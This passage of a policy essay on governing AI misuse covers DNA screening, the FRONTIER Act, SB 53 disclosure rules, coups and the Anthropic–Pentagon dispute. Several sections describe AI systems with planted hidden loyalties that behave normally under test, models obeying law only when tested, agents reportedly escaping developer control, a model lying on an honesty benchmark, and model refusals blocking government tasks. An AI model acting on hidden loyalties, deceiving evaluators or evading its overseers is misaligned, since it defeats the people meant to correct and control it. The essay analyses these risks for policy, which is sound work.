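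The policy's main gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, describes smaller gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy does not reach benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify existing DNA instead of synthesizing it. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, without assured funding.

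AI may widen these gaps by helping someone design a dangerous protein that does not resemble anything on the screening list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. Suppliers could then recognize them as AI designs. But an attacker can choose a design tool that leaves no watermark, so suppliers would still need better screening software.

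Congress could extend screening to every supplier of synthetic DNA, and two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would regulate DNA synthesis more broadly. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced on August 31, as referred to committee. Both bills will lapse in early January, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them in the next Congress into one bill that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. In June, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted to the White House the letter's warning about eroding "knowledge barriers".

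AI executives stand to gain from a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, because it would cost their companies nothing and may weaken the case for duties on their models. They may still be right to support it, because screening works whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and it does not depend on how Congress defines a frontier model. A bill covering all suppliers looks like the best value of any measure against biological misuse.

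The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory for suppliers across the single market, whoever funds the buyer. The proposal is broader than the US policy, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also describes efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. She suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. This would work less well for suppliers that don't sell to the United States.

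Screening is also a case where openness can be harmful. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that helped pay for the Hong trial. They set a goal that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if suppliers meet that goal, up to a fifth of them might not do both, and an attacker needs only one. The three therefore want public disclosures to leave some doubt about which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. A law could give regulators the full test results and make only the averages public.

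### Checking who rents computing power

Cloud companies could similarly check who rents large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. Such checks would require honest customers to do some paperwork and give up some privacy, and a determined buyer could evade them by using a shell company, a reseller or a foreign provider.

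Checks on customers who rent computing power are better suited to detecting the training of frontier models than their misuse, because training takes a conspicuous amount of computing power and using a model does not. A criminal who spends $168 on a network break-in looks like any other small customer, or may just subscribe to a model without renting any chips. The checks are still worth having because they might catch someone training or heavily modifying a model for attacks. Hacking doesn't require most attackers to make a physical purchase comparable to a DNA order, so the law has to rely more on safeguards on the model and on the security of the targets.

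### Drafting the misuse clause

The FRONTIER Act addresses misuse by placing duties on developers rather than by directly forbidding it. Those duties depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the kinds of misuse a safety framework must address. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the usual thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but counts only property losses toward the $1 billion and requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm. For misuse to qualify, the model must provide "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

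The reference to public availability means developers don't have to guard against help that anyone could find in a library. Taken literally, though, it could exclude too much, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial model, and a developer might argue that whatever the model offers is therefore publicly available. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has the better wording, "not otherwise publicly available", and the bill should also include "otherwise".

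A related problem is whether help from a rival's model counts as public. The definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that another model gives them too. The clause on assistance has no such limit. A developer could therefore claim that its model's help with failed experiments poses no catastrophic risk because a free open-weight model gives the same help. If regulators accepted this, one careless release would reduce every other developer's duties.

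The Hong trial shows one way to measure assistance. Both groups had the internet, so the difference in their results roughly measures the help that was not otherwise available. But the bill does not define "materially contribute". Regulators would have to decide whether making a task 1.4 times as likely to succeed is enough, or whether the model must enable an attack that would otherwise have failed. The second test would be hard to apply, since nobody can know what a determined group would have managed without the model.

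Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, and the next section discusses the questions this raises about misuse by the state. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it implies that a developer can't escape responsibility merely because a hacker connected the model to other tools.

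Two hypothetical cases illustrate the definition. In the first, a small group with some training in biology is trying to produce a dangerous virus. Over several months, it describes its failed experiments to a frontier model, which works out what went wrong and suggests unpublished corrections. The developer's pre-release tests had shown that the model could do this. The definition covers the risk because the help is not publicly available, the developer could foresee it, and an outbreak could kill far more than 50 people. The developer's duty applies even if the group fails, because it concerns the risk rather than the result.

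In the other case, a criminal asks the same model to explain a published software flaw and improve the wording of a deceptive email. The criminal then uses a tool bought online to lock the records of a hospital chain, which loses $40 million. This falls outside the definition because the explanation was already on security websites, the model contributed little, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack is still a serious crime, but the developer's framework would not have to address it.

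The bill's application is less clear if a user gives a model a single instruction and it breaks into 300 hospitals over the following month. Regulators might count this as one incident or 300. The losses might also fall short of $1 billion in "property" damage if most of them came from canceled operations and lost business. The bill has a separate category for cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", but it might not apply because the user gave the order. The Zero Energy results make this case realistic, and the bill should count a connected series of attacks as one incident.

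Article 5 of the EU AI Act instead lists prohibited practices. As adopted in 2024, the list has eight entries, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. It applies to companies that sell such systems and organizations that use them, and has no threshold of 50 casualties. A company can usually tell from the list whether its product is prohibited.

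None of the eight entries mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. The EU deals with those mainly through the risk assessments it requires for the most capable general-purpose models. That is sensible, because a list works best for products with one objectionable purpose. Unlike a ban on social scoring systems, a ban on models that understand virology would also remove models that help develop vaccines. A short list could still supplement the American definition by prohibiting the sale of models that a company has modified and marketed for cybercrime, regardless of the amount of damage.

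### Restricting abilities or preparing for their spread

These measures all assume that someone can control access to dangerous abilities, at least for a while. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, doubts that this control can last. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but the cost then falls quickly and many others can match it. She argues that keeping the ability scarce would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. She would instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available, to strengthen society's defenses.

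Later evidence mostly supports her view on the spread of abilities. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the gap holds, the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. But AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

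People who favor restriction can use the same figures to argue against Toner, because a buffer of a few months is too short for most defenses. The new DNA screening policy needs 11 months to take full effect, and vaccines and hospital capacity usually take years. The human immune system is also much harder to fix than software, which a company can patch overnight. On this view, a government should prevent the release of the most dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves the initial release decision to developers, who have a strong incentive to go ahead.

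Toner's approach also needs restrictions, because without some control over the first model with a dangerous ability, there is no buffer to use. The two sides therefore disagree only about how long a restriction can work and how much intrusion it justifies. For hacking, Toner seems closer to the truth, since abilities spread fast and defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws. The case for lasting restrictions is stronger for biology, as long as they focus on materials, which do not become easier to copy each time someone publishes a better model.

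Defense also needs money and attention. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much focus as the threat. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

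Tiered access could help if defenders get the strongest models before attackers can obtain anything similar. But the organizations most likely to apply for early access already have security teams. A rural hospital with two IT staff probably won't apply, and would struggle to act on the results if it did. A law that gives defenders a head start should therefore also pay for someone to use the models on that hospital's behalf, by finding flaws in widely used medical software and making sure the fixes get installed.

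## Limiting misuse by governments and by AI companies

Safeguards against malicious users work because someone other than the user controls the model. A developer can refuse a customer's request, monitor the account and close it. These measures do not help when the person giving the orders runs the company, or when the customer is an army that can insist on a version with fewer restrictions. A chief executive can often have staff retrain the model, and a government can often rewrite the contract. Proposals to restrain executives and governments mostly try to divide control among people who do not answer to one another.

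### How AI could help a few people seize power

Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed help from many people, who might refuse. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, for example, military commanders testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out of parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection if it outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt such a coup.

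The simplest way for a government to misuse AGI is to replace the people who might refuse its orders. It may have ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, to replace analysts, police and eventually soldiers with AI. But if the AI does exactly what the person at the top wants and obeys no one else, each replacement removes someone who could have refused.

A plotter with access to a model's training, such as an AI company executive or a spy, could also give the model a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and daily use until the plotter needed it. If ministries and armed forces had installed the model, the plotter might gain control of both. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

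Finally, a few people may have abilities that nobody else has. Companies use their models internally before releasing them, so for weeks or months a company's leaders could plan strategy or break into networks with a better system than any regulator or rival has.

This is a forecast, since no government yet has AI that could do the work of most of its soldiers, and a plotter with very capable software would still face armed people. But replacing even some government personnel with AI could matter much earlier, because spying on dissidents takes far fewer people once software can read their messages. Limits would also be easier to pass now than after officials have come to depend on the powers being limited.

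### Dividing control over the systems

Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI. Useful principles would forbid officials from using it for partisan ends and prevent any one person from commanding enough AI-run forces to overpower the rest. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one model with a hidden loyalty could not control all of those systems.

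One recommendation is that developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. A legislature could then check a government's plans with AI as capable as the government's own. Sharing access this widely conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, because every additional user could leak or misuse them. A reasonable compromise would be to give access, under strict security, to a few institutions with competing interests, such as the courts and the legislature's auditors.

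Auditing models for secret loyalties is harder. Testing a model's behavior is not enough, because only whoever planted the loyalty knows what would trigger it. Auditors would also need to examine the training data, the code, and records of who changed them. A law could require two people to approve each change and prevent senior executives from bypassing the rule. Employees are the most likely to notice a violation, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers.

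A law could also require developers to publish the principles that a model is supposed to follow, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Outsiders could then see whether the model is supposed to obey the company's chief executive over everyone else, and report behavior that doesn't match the published principles. But a government may use a version of the model with different rules. If those rules must stay secret, the developer could at least give them to a congressional committee.

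### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Another approach is to design AI that can refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should serve their users only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. If an agency head told such an agent to read a journalist's private messages without a required warrant, the agent would refuse. It would not have to report its user or interfere with anyone else.

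*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), by two of the same scholars, argues that governments should verify this behavior before giving agents any official power. A government that tested agents only after replacing its staff with them would have few people left to object if the agents failed.

The agents would have to follow only some laws. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe asks only that AI comply with some defined set of laws, and the 2025 article emphasizes the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Those parts cover the orders a plotter would most need to give, such as orders to make unlawful arrests, but an agent would not have to stop work over a minor paperwork rule.

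It is less clear who should decide what the law means in a doubtful case. If the agent decides, one mistaken reading could spread to thousands of offices at once, and the company that trained the agent would gain influence over how the government interprets the law. Government lawyers could decide, but they may answer to the person who wants the order carried out. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in memos that the department later withdrew. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and rarely see secret programs.

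A workable rule might have AI agents refuse only clearly illegal orders, much as soldiers are required to do. In doubtful cases, the agent could ask a human lawyer outside the chain of command and keep a record for an inspector general or a court. Some illegal orders would still get through, but officials could not give them without leaving evidence.

An AI that follows human preferences may still break an obviously good law, although a reader of O'Keefe's post argued that it would obey. It depends on whose preferences the AI follows, and a general planning a coup would prefer that it help. O'Keefe and colleagues also face a legal difficulty, because they want to impose duties on AI agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this to Spanish law, which recognizes entities without legal personality. The comparison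 makes the idea less strange, but a duty would have little effect unless someone could enforce it against the people who build or operate the agent.

The more serious technical problem is that a model might obey the law when it detects a test and break it later, and a developer with bad intentions could train it to do so. Law-following agents would therefore still need audits for hidden loyalties.

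The law itself may also be unjust, because a ruler who controls the legislature can legalize persecution. Human officials sometimes quietly refuse to enforce cruel laws, but perfectly obedient AI agents would enforce them. Law-following AI could help stop an illegal seizure of power, but it might make a legal one easier.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military use of its Claude models. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic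 dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A better model might be, but the surveillance problem will remain until the law changes.

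On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. The government usually reserves it for foreign adversaries (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*).

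Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

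The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 2–1 ruling that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users requested.

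Lin's findings cast doubt on how much those restrictions mattered to the military. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits on the Pentagon, or of directly seeing how it used Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, raised a broader worry at oral argument, that the model was "still unpredictable". This worry is fair, but it applies to every frontier model, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should get the label.

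The label stands for now. In the brief that Vincent describes, 17 former national security officials argue that the appeals court's ruling governs nationwide because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Without waiting for the case to end, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

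Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to keep the two limits, because it could buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Buying from several providers protects a government against hidden loyalties, but it also lets the government choose the provider with the fewest objections.

### The case for state discretion

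The government has good reasons to object to a supplier's veto. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and officials often have classified information that the company lacks. A dispute over contract terms could also delay an urgent operation. The appeals court's majority described a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way. It would also be inconsistent to worry about AI executives seizing power and then rely on them to decide which military operations are acceptable.

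Strict rules could also lead to deaths. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so a law that required a human to approve every shot would leave the crew defenseless. Rival states may not follow the same rules, and if detailed limits were published, those states would know what to expect.

These are strong arguments against letting suppliers set the limits, but weaker ones against letting Congress do it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and its members answer to voters. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, a carefully written statute would barely restrict what it plans to do, though people would still argue about what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous".

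A statute on surveillance should regulate how agencies use data as well as how they collect it. It could require a court order before an agency uses AI to build profiles of people in the United States whom it does not suspect of anything. A statute on weapons could require a commander to approve the target type, area and duration of an attack, except in defense against incoming missiles and drones. The rules should bind the agencies themselves, so that they could not avoid the rules by switching suppliers or building their own models. Inspectors general and congressional committees could check secret uses without making them public.

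### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

A national law would not restrain other countries' armies. On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific weapons, agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

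The parties left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Their mandate is only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026, quoting the Guardian), so any party can block the result. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had led a push for negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year.

The parties must also agree on how much human control a weapon needs. A rule could require someone to approve each target, or it could let a commander send drones to attack any vehicle in an area. Supporters of a treaty could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating outside the convention, as countries did with land mines in the 1990s. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the leading military powers probably wouldn't join. Even nonbinding rules could help by giving legislatures a definition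 to copy into national law.

### Testing the FRONTIER Act's exclusion

According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". California's SB 53 has a similar exclusion, but states have little choice because the Constitution limits their power to regulate federal operations. Congress doesn't face that limit, so the exclusion in the federal bill needs a separate justification.

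There is a reasonable case for exempting lawful military operations from a developer's duty to prevent catastrophes. Armed forces lawfully use weapons that can kill 50 people, and a developer would struggle to treat every such use as a catastrophe. But under this exemption, the developer must judge whether an operation is lawful when it may know nothing about it. The government could say that a secret legal opinion had approved the operation, and the developer would have no practical way to check.

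Removing the exclusion would do little to limit surveillance. Even an illegal program that profiled every American would fall short of the definition's casualty and damage thresholds, as would a bloodless coup.

It is less clear whether the definition covers an attack by autonomous weapons. It includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would constitute murder. If a military drone mistook a wedding for an enemy convoy and killed 60 people, lawyers would have to decide whether the attack was lawful before they could say whether the definition covered it. Developers need to know before release what their safety frameworks must cover, and they can't if the answer depends on whether a future attack is lawful.

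The definition also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But a chief executive who secretly trains a model to obey him after the government installs it might argue that the model is under its developer's control, since he runs the developer. The bill should say that a developer's control means control through its authorized procedures, and that nobody in the company can authorize a hidden loyalty.

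A better version would keep a narrow exclusion for properly authorized military and intelligence operations, and limit government use in a separate part of the law that applies whether or not there are casualties. It would also require safety frameworks to cover misuse by the developer's own leaders. Congress should be equally careful with any power it gives officials over the companies, including the power to suspend a model in an emergency, since an administration could use it to punish a company it dislikes.

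## Requiring developers to disclose their risks and safeguards

Disclosure laws require developers to write down what their models can do and what safeguards the models have. California's SB 53, the first such US law for frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish and follow rules that they choose themselves, but it doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

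### The safety framework

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. The most important are the capability thresholds the developer uses to recognize a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies to such a model, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, responds to safety incidents, and manages risks from using its models internally. The remaining subjects are technical standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

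The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but the approach can be minimal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company could satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses them, though readers could then at least compare the company with its rivals.

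Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could arguably drop an inconvenient test, release the model the next day, and tell the public four weeks later. The FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days for the justification. It would be better if a change that weakens a framework took effect only after the developer had published it.

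### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must also report on risk, by summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their frameworks. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with most new models.

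The law does not define a substantial modification, so developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its risk evaluations of the older model. Google then said it had also run additional safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggests that the update had been running on a new model. A regulator could prevent such disputes by treating a large jump in test scores as a substantial modification, whatever the company calls the product.

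### Models used only inside the company

Transparency reports are due only on release, so SB 53 separately covers models that a company uses internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the secure portal for these summaries.

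Only staff with a specific need may read the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute lets the office share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

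Keeping the summaries confidential makes sense, since they may describe an unreleased product or a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The bigger problem is that the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that carries out few assessments has little to send. The law also doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model seemed to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, which requires safeguards before development can continue. Outsiders could not check this claim because OpenAI had not published a report on the model.

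In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The request came in the last days of the legislative session. It would help if the summaries also had to identify each internal model above a developer's thresholds, the systems it can reach, and who monitors it.

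### Redactions and who sees the rest

A developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the information away, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 does not require the developer to send that full version to the state. The attorney general can demand it in an investigation, but a company may resist. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

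Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable concern about training methods, but a company can publish a threshold and a test result without explaining how it built the model. A more serious concern is that disclosure will help attackers. A list of prompts that get past a filter would be useful to criminals, and even disclosing that a model can troubleshoot virus experiments would help them choose which model to try.

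Redaction deals with both concerns, but the developer decides what to remove and could easily describe an embarrassing result as sensitive. Regulators should therefore receive the full documents automatically, while the public gets the conclusions and enough evidence to judge them. Regulators would need good security, since their files would be an obvious target for spies.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact "risk-prevention mechanisms" from their transparency reports, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Read broadly, that phrase could cover every safeguard on a model. The Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce set standards for justifying redactions, but the exception itself should cover only details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

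### The European Union's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Its safety and security chapter also calls for a framework and a report on each model, but mainly for officials to read. Signatories send both to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

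| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk | Public, with redactions |
| Report on a model | Public by release | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary on the same condition | Public by release |
| Regular review | Framework yearly | Framework yearly; reports on the most capable models usually every six months | Framework yearly |
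| Who decides the detail | Developer | Code sets detailed measures | Regulator sets a minimum |

The Code is also more specific about what signatories must cover. They must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also describe how they intend a model to behave and justify their conclusion that its risks are acceptable.

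OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. It covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention, so Californians can read about OpenAI's approach to that risk partly because of European rules. But the document calls the approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for the risk.

The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

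The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so it cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in the Code. But a signatory that breaks one would have to show that it met the Act's requirements some other way. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, have to do this from the start.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's approach had an early test in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards, which on its reading included protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires companies to follow their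 frameworks, so leaving out required protections would have been illegal.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company argued that the extra protections applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Calvin replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

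OpenAI's good faith would only partly protect it in court. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A judge would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI might still win if the wording was ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

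California sued OpenAI on November 15, as announced in the state Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit, brought under unfair competition and public nuisance law, concerns the July hack and similar incidents, not the GPT-5.3-Codex release. But it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so the court may have to consider how far a company is bound by its safety promises.

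By then the Midas Project had made another complaint, alleging that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework describes such tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had instead published assessments under its separate Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

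This complaint also depends on loose wording. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", but does not plainly promise to publish the tiers. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the results of its assessments under its framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it should have published at least a summary. If it did not, it would have to explain why assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable for some of the most capable models in the world.

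### Why a vague framework is safer for the developer

Suppose two developers both plan to test new models for help with biological weapons. The first promises in its framework to run a named test, consult three outside experts, and withhold any model that scores above a stated level. The second promises only "appropriate evaluations where warranted". Under pressure from a competitor, both release a model after finishing half of their planned tests. The public faces the same risk from each, but only the first developer has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will probably advise it to make vaguer promises in its next framework.

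Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, linked dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI now has two documents as well. A company may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, such as experimenting with a voluntary policy without legal risk, but the law then binds it only to the weaker one.

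A precise promise is much easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because xAI had given a specific number, anyone could see the conflict without access to the company's records.

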